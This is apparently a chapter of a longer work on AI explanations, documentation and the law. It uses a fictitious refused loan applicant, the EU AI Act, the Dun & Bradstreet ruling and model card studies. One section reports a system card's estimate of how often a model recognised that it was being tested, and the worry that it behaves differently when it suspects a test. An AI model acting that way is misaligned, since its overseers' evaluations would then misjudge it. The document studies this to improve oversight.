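The Act treats the credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. The provider must write the technical file before selling the model and keep it for ten years. Regulators can demand the file, but the public has no general right to see it.

The instructions for use go to the lender. Refused applicants don't receive them, though they have separate rights. Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, examined the Act's duties for software that helps hospital staff decide which patients can leave intensive care. They found that the Act mainly regulates providers and deployers and contains little that directly addresses the clinicians who use the predictions. Explanation methods can help a provider with its duties on transparency and human oversight, but the provider also needs risk management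 and legal assessments.

High-risk systems must also log events automatically. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months unless other laws set a different period, and banks keep them as part of their financial records. An applicant who complains to a non-bank lender after eight months might therefore find that the log of the refusal no longer exists, even though the general description of the model is kept for ten years.

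The Act leaves the contents of the logs fairly open. It lists minimum entries for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, but not for credit scoring. A lender could probably keep a lawful log that doesn't include the letter it sent.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It gave late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities as reasons. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, gives the current dates:

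- *2 August 2025:* rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, began to apply.
- *2 December 2027:* rules begin to apply to the Act's listed high-risk uses, including credit scoring.
- *2 August 2028:* rules begin to apply to high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* notes that the Omnibus simplifies documentation for small and medium-sized firms and for somewhat larger ones.

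Another amendment concerns companies that turn an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one. If a lender adapted a general office assistant to assess loans, the lender would become the provider. The original provider would have to supply technical documentation, list known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use might be enough. The lender would then still have to produce a technical file for regulators, but might not know enough about the system's design to describe it.

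For general-purpose models, the European Commission points providers to a code of practice, which includes the Model Documentation Form. Providers enter the model's architecture, size, licence, permitted uses, training process, data, computing power and energy use. The form marks whether each item is for the EU's AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. Authorities receive their items on request, and publication is voluntary, so the form is more useful to a company building loan software than to a loan applicant. Following the code doesn't create a legal presumption that the provider has complied. Only harmonised standards can do that, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for these models.

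### A decision record for the refused applicant

A *decision record* links the general documents to one person's case. The fictitious record below is for the applicant with no steady job and high debt. For each field, the last column gives the question that nobody can answer reliably without it.

| Field | Entry | Question that fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and sources | No steady job (employment register, last entry in March); high debt (credit report of 2 June) | Was the information correct? |
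| Model version | Loan model 3.2, with a code that identifies the exact file | Which model made this assessment, and does it give the same result again? |
| Score | 50 | Does a second run match what the lender used? |
| Threshold | 65, in force since 1 January | Did the lender hold everyone to the same standard? |
| Explanation method and reference | Exact Shapley values; reference applicant with a steady job and low debt, who scores 95; job −27.5, debt −17.5 | What do the two numbers mean, and can an auditor reproduce them? |
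| Text sent | Full letter of 9 June, including "Less debt alone would not have been enough" | Was the applicant told the truth? |
| Human reviewer | A. Novak, loan officer; opened the file for six minutes and confirmed the refusal | Who answers for the decision, and did that person consider it? |
| Appeal | On 23 June the applicant sent payslips showing a steady job since April; new score 70; A. Silva approved the loan on 2 July | Did the challenge change anything, and why? |

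A lender that still has the model and the inputs can rerun the model to recover a missing score, but it usually can't recover missing inputs from the score, because in a realistic model many applicants get the same score. The record also needs the inputs as they stood on the day of the decision, since the employment register may have been updated by the time of the appeal.

The reference applicant is easy to leave out of the record. If it is missing, an auditor who chose a different one would get different numbers and might conclude that the lender had invented the −17.5.

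The record needs a separate field for the letter, because the letter can contain a false promise even when the archived Shapley values are correct. The reviewer's name alone is weak evidence of review, because staff can confirm refusals without reading them. The time spent on the file is a rough check, since an officer who confirms hundreds of refusals within seconds of opening them is probably not reviewing them.

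If the lender used a language model, the entry for the version would have to include the prompt, the settings and any documents the software retrieved. The lender might still be unable to repeat the assessment, because the company that runs the model may have withdrawn that version. It would therefore be sensible to store the complete output as well.

A lender can also search its decision records for errors that may have affected many applicants. If twenty appeals succeed because the employment register was out of date, the lender can look for other refusals based on the same register, including those of people who never appealed. This requires storing a lot of personal data, so the lender needs to limit access to the records and set a date for deleting them.

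### A proposal to collect the evidence automatically

Goncalves and Correia (2026), in *Engineering Explainable AI Systems for GDPR-Aligned Decision Transparency*, propose software that would assemble such records as it runs. (The GDPR is the EU's data protection law.) They argue that many organisations produce explanations as isolated reports, with little connection to the decision, the reviewer's actions or the audit log. Their framework, XAI-Compliance-by-Design, divides an AI system into five layers:

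- *Data* collects and prepares the inputs and enforces limits on their use and storage.
- *Model* trains and runs numbered versions, and stops the release of a version that fails its checks.
- *Explanation* runs methods such as SHAP or LIME and compares the results with preset criteria.
- *Audit* stores the inputs, versions, explanations and outcomes, and produces reports.
- *Interface* shows the result to people and lets them override it.

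Evidence moves from the data layer towards the interface, and corrections move back. For example, if loan officers kept overriding refusals because the employment data was old, the lender could change a rule so that the software rejects register entries older than a set limit. A central component stores the decision records and every version of the rules, so an auditor can see which rule applied on a given day.

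Goncalves and Correia match legal duties with the evidence that would show compliance and an event that should trigger a review. For traceability, the evidence is a record of the decision's origins, and the trigger is a missing required field. This seems the most useful part of the proposal, because a lender that made the reference applicant a required field would find out it was missing on the day of the refusal, when someone could still fill it in. The framework also protects old entries by *hash-chaining*. Each entry includes a short code computed from the previous one, so altering an entry later breaks the chain.

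Nobody has shown that the framework works. Goncalves and Correia state that they report no measured results, and their only example is an imagined system that looks for suspicious network traffic. They propose testing the framework against ordinary software that has documentation but doesn't route the evidence, and measuring, among other things, the share of decisions with a complete record and the delay that logging causes.

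Even a successful test of that kind would leave two problems. To save time, the framework allows a minimal record for every decision, with fuller explanations only in samples or audits. The minimal record contains "fingerprints" of the input and output, codes that can show whether a stored file has changed but can't recreate a lost one. A lender that kept only the fingerprints could not answer the applicant's appeal.

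The other problem is that the plan would test whether explanations remain stable over time, not whether they are faithful to the model, and a false explanation can be stable. The classifiers that Slack and colleagues built to deceive LIME would keep producing the same harmless-looking result, and the software would file it as evidence each time. Hash-chaining would not reveal the error, because it only detects changes made to an entry after it is filed.

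### How complete the published documents are

Lenders rarely publish decision records, but researchers can study model cards in large numbers. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 99.6% had a card, 85.0% stated a licence and 75.2% included safety fields, but only 21.2% referred to an acceptable-use policy. Alibaba has such a policy for its Qwen models, but the cards don't mention it.

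The figure for safety is probably too high, because Chae and colleagues looked for keywords from a US government list of AI risks, and a card can contain a keyword without any useful information. They found that safety sections often gave general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", without describing the tests or the failures that developers had observed. Many cards also left out whether developers had trained the model on another model's output, so users could not tell where its behaviour came from.

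Information about how a model works internally is even scarcer. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face model cards. Over 90% covered architecture, performance metrics and computing requirements, but over 80% had no information on interpretability.

*Learning From the Best* (2026) reports somewhat better results. Of 18 popular cards, 12 had sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse. But the median length of these cards was about 1,040 words, more than twice the median for popular cards in general, so the sample may be unusually thorough.

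In the largest count, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used software to convert the Hugging Face pages of 97,940 models into machine-readable inventories. The model-card section of these inventories was 19.5% complete on average and never more than 50% complete. About 73% of the inventories named a licence and 39% named a dataset. Only 211 models had a description with real content.

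These numbers partly reflect the software. Two fields, for compliance with standards and for the system's degree of autonomy, were empty in every inventory, and the field for the subject area was filled in only four. More developers than that probably mentioned their model's subject area somewhere on the page. The overall score of 54 out of 100, by contrast, is inflated, because 20 of the 100 points are for required fields such as the inventory's serial number, which every inventory had.

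Language models can draft missing model cards, but they need source material. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026), withholding the research paper about a model left considerably more sections empty. Automation can therefore save developers some writing, but it can't supply test results that nobody recorded.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores large AI companies on 100 items of disclosure. In the latest edition, from December 2025, 13 companies averaged about 41, compared with 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024 (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so readers can't tell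 how far a high score in a model card reflects memorised answers.

The fall from 58 to 41 reflects changes to the index as well as declining openness. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, explains that the researchers added new items and raised the standard for several others. They also scored some companies for the first time, including the two lowest scorers. But new entrants don't explain why Meta lost 29 points and Mistral 37. Some companies also stopped publishing information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

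### How a finding from inside a model reaches the public

System cards for the most capable models are much longer than most model cards. Anthropic published one for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviews its sections in turn, including those that summarise training, test for dangerous biological and cyber capabilities, assess safety when the model acts as an agent, and report an outside evaluation by the research organisation METR.

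The card also contains findings from the model's internals, among them an estimate of how often the model noticed that it was being tested. The LessWrong post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, describes how Anthropic produced it:

1. Anthropic ran automated audits of the model's behaviour and kept the transcripts.
2. An investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript and the related read-outs.
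3. A judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 1 means no sign that the model treated the situation as a test. Scores from 2 to 5 mean that the evidence was weak or had no connection to anything the model did. A score of 6 or more means that the read-outs connected the state to a concrete choice.
4. Anthropic published the share of transcripts that scored 6 or more.

The share was 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. The published findings reduced a vast number of activations to a single percentage for each model.

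The post mainly criticises the card for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. This is a serious omission, because the 43% figure alone doesn't show whether the audits understate or exaggerate the danger. They would understate it if the model behaves better when it suspects a test, and exaggerate it if the model behaves worse because it assumes that nothing real is at stake.

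Readers can't check the scores either, because they would need the transcripts and read-outs, and preferably the activations, which Anthropic doesn't release. The decisive step from 5 to 6 also depends on connecting an internal state to a choice, and the experiments by Karvonen and colleagues suggest that read-outs are weak evidence for that connection.

Corrections to earlier cards show which errors outsiders can find. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) changed the summary of its Claude Mythos 5 card to describe alignment risk as "very low" instead of "low", to match a later section. Any careful reader could have noticed that mismatch. The same update corrected the description of a grading change that had not been in place when Anthropic produced the published scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview originally included a quotation that came from Claude Opus 4.6, and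 Anthropic removed the quotation the next day. An outsider could hardly have spotted either mistake. Publishing corrections is good practice, but it depends on the company finding its own errors.

Companies have a legitimate reason to withhold some details. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a trade-off in which openness supports accountability but can also help people who want to cause harm. An independent auditor with access to the transcripts and read-outs could check a figure like the 43% without publishing them.

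### Whether documentation changes conduct

Critics worry that developers fill in these documents as a formality, and there is some evidence for this in model cards. Chae and colleagues found that the depth of a model's documentation on risks and permitted use had almost no relation to how often the model was downloaded. It depended more on who developed the model. Users evidently don't avoid poorly documented models, at least among the 500 most popular, so developers have little commercial reason to write more than a general warning.

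*Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026), which concerns child sexual abuse material, argues that disclosing safeguards helps only if a model's release depends on having them, and at present developers can release models without any. An honest card may even help offenders find the models that are easiest to misuse. But the paper also cites a 2022 study in which filling in model cards led developers to think further about ethical issues, and it presents the card as a chance for developers to pause and assess their safeguards. The study is evidence that cards affect developers' thinking, but it doesn't show that the developers built different models.

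The Transparency Index provides evidence that outside pressure changed what companies disclosed, but that the change was easy to reverse. In 2024 its researchers asked developers to submit reports, and 14 did. On average, these companies disclosed new information on 16.6 of the index's 100 items, and some set up internal procedures for preparing the reports. For the 2025 edition, some important companies submitted no report, and the researchers themselves had to collect information on six of the 13 companies.

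This evidence is about disclosure, and it doesn't establish that better-documented models are safer or that their users make fairer decisions. Researchers also can't easily find out whether explanations have improved as documentation has spread, because the standardised data needed to track explainability over time don't exist, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

Documentation is more likely to change what organisations do when something they want depends on it. The AI Act will make the technical file a condition of selling a high-risk system, which gives providers a stronger reason to run the tests it has to describe. A provider could still write a poor file, especially where it assesses its own compliance. Lenders could set a similar condition for themselves without waiting for the law. Their software could hold back each refusal letter until every required field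 in the decision record is filled in, and someone could regularly check a sample of the entries against the original documents.

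## Legal duties to explain, and whether an explanation lets a person challenge a decision

A decision record helps a refused applicant only if the lender has to share what is in it. In the EU, the main duty to do so comes from the GDPR, which has applied since 2018. Its Article 15(1)(h) gives people who face automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about whether this meant an explanation of one's own case or only a general description of the system. The EU Court of Justice settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), ruling that people are entitled to an explanation of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced for them.

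### A phone contract for ten euros a month

In this case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment had rated her credit as too poor. Dun & Bradstreet, which carried out the assessment, told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed trade secrecy for the rest. It also sent her a score that showed very good credit.

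In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this explanation was inadequate. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough, so CK went to court again. The second court's expert thought she should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earn the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

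In CK's case, the Court of Justice held that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data, briefly and in plain language. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed account of every step is concise and intelligible enough. A company can't refuse to give an explanation because its model is complex. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used and, according to the Court's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how the company used it.

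The Court also said that the Austrian court "could" accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result. Such a statement is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the Court did not make it compulsory.

The word "actually" in the test means that a plausible account of how credit scoring usually works is not enough if this company did something else. The Court in effect made faithfulness a legal requirement. It is less clear how CK could check whether an explanation is faithful. She can inspect her own data under another part of Article 15, and the company has to explain why its two results differed, but the Court did not give her the expert's list of scores. For anything that involves other people's data or trade secrets, she depends on a regulator or a judge.

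A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion.

### Other laws, and the problem of the human reviewer

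Several other laws bear on a refused loan:

| Law | Decisions covered | What it requires | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Decisions made solely by automated means, with serious effects | An explanation of how the company used the person's data | In force |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive | Credit assessments that involve automated processing | An explanation, a chance to respond and a review by a person | Applies from 20 November 2026, through national laws |
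| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on the output of most listed high-risk systems | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Unclear |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Refusals of credit, automated or not | The specific principal reasons | In force |
| Canada's Guideline E-23 | Models used by federally regulated banks and insurers | Management of the risks from models, including poor explainability | Takes effect on 1 May 2027 |

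The GDPR's restriction to solely automated decisions used to leave a gap. When one company calculated a score and another acted on it, the first could claim that it had made no decision, and the second that it did not know how the score was calculated. The Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on that score.

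It is less clear whether the applicant with no steady job has a right to an explanation, because the lender ran the model itself and A. Novak, the loan officer, spent six minutes on the file before confirming the refusal. If Novak actually considered the case, the decision was not solely automated, and the applicant may have no firm GDPR right to an explanation. The lender would then have avoided the duty to explain by adding a safeguard. If Novak always confirms what the model proposes, a court would probably treat the decision as solely automated despite the signature, as the reasoning in the SCHUFA case suggests. The review times and overrides in the decision records would therefore be evidence of which rights the applicant has.

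This question matters less for ordinary loans because the Consumer Credit Directive also applies when a person makes the final decision. The consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing, and can ask for a member of staff to review the assessment. This is probably now the applicant's most useful right, but it doesn't cover mortgages, and its value depends on how each country has written it into national law.

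Article 86 of the AI Act works similarly across many more fields. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, people are entitled to an explanation from the deployer when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, argued in an opinion piece that the article may have limited practical effect because the GDPR already provides a similar right. That seems right for loans, but when a human recruiter rejects someone based on a software ranking, Article 86 may be that person's only right to an explanation.

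### Whether Article 86 has started to apply

Before the EU amended the AI Act, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page gave 2 August 2026 as the article's starting date. The amended text in the Official Journal of the European Union postpones three sections of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the postponement does not mention, and the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, confirms that the Act's general starting date did not change. The right to an explanation under Article 86 therefore already exists in law.

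Probably no one can use Article 86 yet. The rule that classifies credit scoring as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections, so a lender could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk before December 2027. Under another amended clause, if a high-risk system is already in use when Chapter III starts to apply, the Act covers its operators only if its design changes significantly after that date. This condition seems to apply to every loan model now in use, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. No court has ruled on these arguments, but an applicant refused today would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone.

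### Reasons for refusal in the United States, and Canada's rules for banks

US law requires less, but it applies to every lender, whether or not the lender uses AI. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must give the specific principal reasons for a refusal or tell applicants that they can request them. "You did not reach the required score" is not specific enough. The reasons must match the factors the lender scored, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that using a complicated algorithm does not excuse a lender from this duty. The bureau withdrew dozens of its guidance documents in 2025, but the duty comes from the Act and the regulation.

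The official commentary on Regulation B suggests two ways to pick the reasons for a refusal based on a credit score. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. As with Shapley values, the choice of reference affects the explanation. In the loan example, people who only just pass differ from the applicant only in having a steady job, so a lender using the first method would give the lack of a steady job as the sole reason and would not mention debt.

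In Guideline E-23, Canada's banking supervisor tells banks and insurers to keep an inventory of their models, including those they buy from others, and to rate and control the risks throughout each model's life. A bank that follows the guideline should be better able to explain why it refused a loan. However, the guideline governs the bank's relationship with its supervisor and gives borrowers no right to an explanation.

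### The loan letter against the Court's test

The corrected loan letter does fairly well under the Court's test because it names the data the lender considered and states what difference a steady job or less debt would have made. The earlier version would have failed because it made a false promise about debt.

The part the letter explains least well is how the lender used the data. The figures of 27.5 and 17.5 points are correct for the chosen reference, but few readers could work out from them what the model does. It would be better to write, "A steady job and low debt each add points, and having both adds more." This describes the principle the lender applied, which is what the Court asked for.

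The letter also omits the lender's source, an out-of-date employment register. The Court treats checking one's data as part of the general right of access, so the lender may be allowed to leave the source out of the explanation. Here the phrase "not having a steady job" was enough to alert the applicant to the error. If there had been fifty inputs instead of two, a letter listing only the most important ones could easily have left out the one with the error.

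### How well current methods fit the law

Sovrano and colleagues translated Article 86 into properties that an explanation method should have. The explanation must include only inputs that influenced the result, leave out none that did, stay much the same when the case barely changes, and be short. Resistance to manipulation counts half as much as the other properties, and completeness, meaning coverage of the model's full rationale, doesn't count at all. The paper divides each method's marks out of 5 by five, averages them within three groups and then averages the groups. SHAP comes first:

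(1.0 for faithfulness + 0.8 for robustness + 0.6 for brevity) / 3 = 0.8

Anchors, a method that produces short if-then rules, comes second with 0.68. RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP values to build rules, comes third with 0.67. By the same formula, the counterfactual method DiCE also gets 0.67, despite having the lowest possible mark for stability.

A method with the worst mark for every property would still score 0.2, so SHAP's 0.8 does not mean that it meets 80% of the requirements. Sovrano and colleagues warn against treating the scores as proof of compliance. None of the properties measures whether the recipient learns what difference other data would have made, which is the kind of statement the Court suggested might be enough. Article 86 also requires an explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure. For the loan, this means whether Novak was free to overrule the score and how the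 officer used it. No explanation method can calculate that, so the lender has to get it from its records and staff.

A wider 2024 review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya, Marco Huber and colleagues compared the requirements for explanations in several areas of European law, including data protection, product liability and the duties of company directors. They concluded that each area requires different properties and that current methods do not fully satisfy any of them. The methods fell short mainly in the correctness of their explanations and in estimating how confident a reader can be in them. The problems with correctness are unsurprising given the methods' results in tests of faithfulness, and they are also a legal risk after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

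Górski argues that a decision needs a legal justification as well as a technical explanation. No explanation method can show that a lender may lawfully give employment so much weight, so the lender still has to justify that itself, even if its letter describes the loan model accurately.

### Which errors a counterfactual can reveal

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish this kind of justification, which concerns the use of a model on everyone, from two things an individual might want. One is *recourse*, advice on how to get a better result next time. The other is *contestability*, which they define as information a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. This information only has to show a serious possibility of error, enough to trigger a review, rather than prove the decision wrong.

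Developers mostly design counterfactuals for recourse, to show people what they could change to get a different decision. An example is "With a steady job, you would have been approved." People who want to challenge a decision need different counterfactuals. "If you had been white, you would have been approved" gives an applicant strong grounds for a challenge, though it is useless as advice. Software that looks for changes people can make will skip race, gender and age, which are often the inputs that matter in a challenge. Lenders also have a reason to avoid counterfactuals that applicants could use against them.

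Huang and Grote go through three kinds of error:

- *Discrimination.* The right counterfactual can be powerful evidence, but there may be many to check. An applicant might get the same refusal as a white woman or as a man of their own race, and yet be accepted as a white man. With two suspect characteristics there are three combinations to test, and with five there are 31, even if each characteristic has only one alternative.
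- *A pattern that doesn't fit the person.* In an invented example, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual reveals that the diet made the difference. Vegan diets often contain little iron, so the pattern is sensible in general. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The counterfactual exposes the mistake, but only to someone who knows all this.
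- *Wrong data.* A bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual would reveal the error if it happened to mention the ratio and a threshold that she already meets. It would be much simpler to show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

The point about wrong data is the most useful in practice, because the remedy is cheap and doesn't depend on any explanation method. A lender could attach the inputs and their sources to every refusal. The discrimination example is optimistic, because a query about race works only if race is one of the model's inputs, and many lenders don't collect it. If the model relies on postcodes that correlate with race, a query can change the postcode but not the applicant's race, and the result is hard to interpret. Detecting discrimination then requires comparing groups of borrowers, as with the mortgage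 rates.

### Letting people choose the queries

Huang and Grote's remedy is to let people put several of their own queries to the model. An applicant who suspects their age counted against them could test that directly, and the lender would have less opportunity to select convenient explanations. Applicants also know facts about themselves that the lender does not. Conversational tools such as TalkToModel already run queries of this kind, so the technology is not a great obstacle.

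Queries would have to be limited, because anyone who can ask enough of them can copy a model or infer private information about the people in its training data. In the loan example, three queries would reveal the whole table of scores. People may also not know what to ask. Kyle Behm, a job applicant in the United States whose case Huang and Grote discuss, knew about his bipolar disorder but may not have realised that it mattered for a personality test. Huang and Grote therefore suggest adding case workers with legal, statistical and specialist knowledge, who would help people choose their queries and interpret the answers. They also suggest extending model cards to list the inputs that matter most on average.

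The proposal would be expensive, and applicants with good advisers could learn to game the model. Huang and Grote acknowledge both problems and leave open how much cost is reasonable. They have not tested the proposal on real applicants, so nobody knows whether five queries would usually be enough to find an error, or whether most people would use them. A lender could learn a good deal from a small trial using refusals it later reversed.

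Other critics would give up on individual explanations and have independent institutions test models, much as regulators test medicines. Grote argued for this in an earlier paper with a co-author. The new paper objects that relying on such testing alone would leave individuals with no part in defending their own interests. A practical objection is that an institution could certify the loan model as accurate without discovering that one applicant's register entry was out of date.

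### What partial explanations have achieved

Despite these weaknesses, an incomplete explanation can still be useful. If a challenge only has to trigger a review, a single fact can be enough, and the reviewer can then demand the rest. Court cases provide some evidence that this happens.

CK never saw Dun & Bradstreet's formula. But her score showed good credit, while the refusal gave bad credit as the reason, and she needed no knowledge of statistics to see the contradiction. It became part of the case before the Court of Justice, which held that the company must explain the discrepancy. Behm had even less information. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil writes in *Weapons of Math Destruction* that a friend of Behm's who worked at the supermarket told him the personality test had ruled him out. That information led to a legal challenge over questions that resembled a mental health assessment.

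Fuller disclosure can do much more to help people challenge a decision, as a case from Idaho shows. The state used a formula to set care budgets for disabled people and cut many of those budgets without properly explaining why. People affected by the cuts obtained details of the formula through a lawsuit, *K. W. v. Armstrong*, and their experts found serious flaws in it. In 2016 a federal court ruled that the state's use of the formula violated the plaintiffs' right to due process. The flaws affected thousands of people, and a letter about one person's budget would probably not have revealed them.

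This evidence is biased, because a case reaches court only if someone has noticed a problem. Nobody has counted the people who received a partial explanation, found it convincing and gave up on a good claim. The experiment with an imaginary court ruling suggests there could be many. More than five years after the first court found the explanation in her case inadequate, CK was still waiting for a better one. People can start a challenge with a partial explanation, but to win they usually need evidence that only the company has.

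### Who holds the evidence

The company that has to explain a decision may not have that evidence either. If the lender bought its loan model from a software company, the lender would owe the applicant an explanation under Article 86, but the software company is the one that knows how the model works and what data it was trained on.

The lender can do a lot without this knowledge. To correct the loan letter, it only needed to run the model twice more, and an outside supplier could allow that without revealing its code. The lender is in a much worse position if the contract forbids test queries, if the supplier has replaced the version that made the decision, or if the applicant claims that the training data contained few people like them.

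The AI Act deals with part of the chain. Article 25, which has been postponed until December 2027, will require the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs. The amendments of July 2026 added fines for breaking this rule. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model. A company that builds loan software on someone else's language model will therefore have a legal basis for demanding information about it. The written agreement is between the provider and its suppliers, so a lender that buys the finished product receives the instructions for use and whatever else it has negotiated.

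A sensible contract would let the lender run queries on the exact model version used for any past decision for as long as an applicant can complain. It would also require the supplier to identify every input and its source, give notice before withdrawing a version, and help when a court or regulator asks questions. Small lenders may find it hard to get such terms from a large supplier. They would have a better chance if they asked before buying, or if several asked together.

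The last of these terms matters because, under the Court's procedure for trade secrets, a company that objects to disclosure must submit the disputed information to a court or authority, and a lender cannot submit a formula it never had. Under the GDPR, a data protection authority can also demand information from a *processor*, a company that handles personal data on the lender's behalf. This power would cover a supplier that runs the model on its own servers, but it might not cover one that sold the lender a copy of the software and never handles applicants' data.

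The amended AI Act also lets public bodies that enforce equality law obtain a system's documentation through the authority that supervises AI products, which must request it from the provider or deployer if necessary. Once providers have to write technical files for credit-scoring systems, an applicant who suspects discrimination could ask an equality body to obtain a file that the lender has never seen.

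## What is lost when a very large model is explained briefly

An equality body that obtained the technical file, the weights and every activation would still have to decide what to read. Take a language model that is small by current standards, with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each layer's activation. For a text of 1,000 tokens it computes

32 × 4,096 × 1,000 = 131,072,000

activation values, not counting the intermediate steps inside each layer. Reading one value a second would take more than four years. The person who asks why the model gave its answer will read perhaps 100 words.

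The comparison overstates the problem in one respect. The text and the weights together determine all of these values, so an engineer who has the model can recompute them. For that engineer, the text is already a complete description of the activations, but it does not explain them. Readers still need to know which values mattered, and a short explanation has to select those values, whatever method produced the read-out.

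### Faithful to which question?

Which values mattered depends on the question. The feature for Texas explains why the model answered "Austin" and not "Sacramento", so "The model identified the state as Texas" may be a faithful answer to that question. It doesn't explain why the model answered in English, which depends on another part of the same computation. Similarly, the lack of a steady job explains why the lender refused the applicant, but the 45-point gap from the best score also depends on debt.

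Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that different ways of dividing a network into parts may suit different purposes, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception. Biologists similarly study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules without treating one level as the true one. Interpretability researchers, by contrast, have often looked for a single correct division, so they treat it as a defect when a sparse autoencoder splits one feature into several narrower ones under different settings.

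Some explanations are still better than others. An answer to a specific question can be false, like the promise about debt in the first loan letter. But calling an explanation "faithful" is incomplete without naming the question it answers. Shapley values correctly divide the gap between two scores, yet the impossibility theorems show that they can be no better than guessing at what would raise the score.

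An experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) illustrates how a shorter summary suits some questions better than others. A sparse autoencoder normally lists features for every token, so even a short conversation can yield thousands to millions of entries. Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson instead trained one on activations averaged over a whole turn of the conversation. If each list had 50 entries, a 400-token reply would yield 50 entries rather than 20,000.

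In one example, a model gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The correct answer is 88. The strongest token-by-token features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest averaged features concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged both kinds of list. The token-by-token lists were better for picking out a particular turn from ten, scoring 95% against 74% for the averaged lists. But Sonnet chose the averaged list as the better complete description of a turn 77% of the time. An auditor looking for wrong answers would probably want the shorter, averaged list, and one looking for the phrase that caused a reply would want the token-by-token list. Sonnet's choices are also closer to a measure of plausibility than of faithfulness.

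### Whether only a few values matter

But most of the 131 million values may be irrelevant to any one answer. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open language model that uses only some of its parts for each token. They analyzed its *neurons*, each of which is a single number in the intermediate step inside a layer. When they disabled the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those parts, the model's average error in predicting text rose by only 2.9%.

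That result covers everything the model does with ordinary text, so a single answer may need far fewer neurons. The Dallas experiment supports this, because swapping one feature was enough to change the capital. But the remaining 7.8% is still a lot, since the same share of the 131 million values would be about 10 million. Tigges and colleagues also chose the weakest activations again on each run, so they did not find a small, fixed part of the network that is enough on its own. And an average over ordinary text can hide a serious loss on a rare task, which may be the one someone wants explained.

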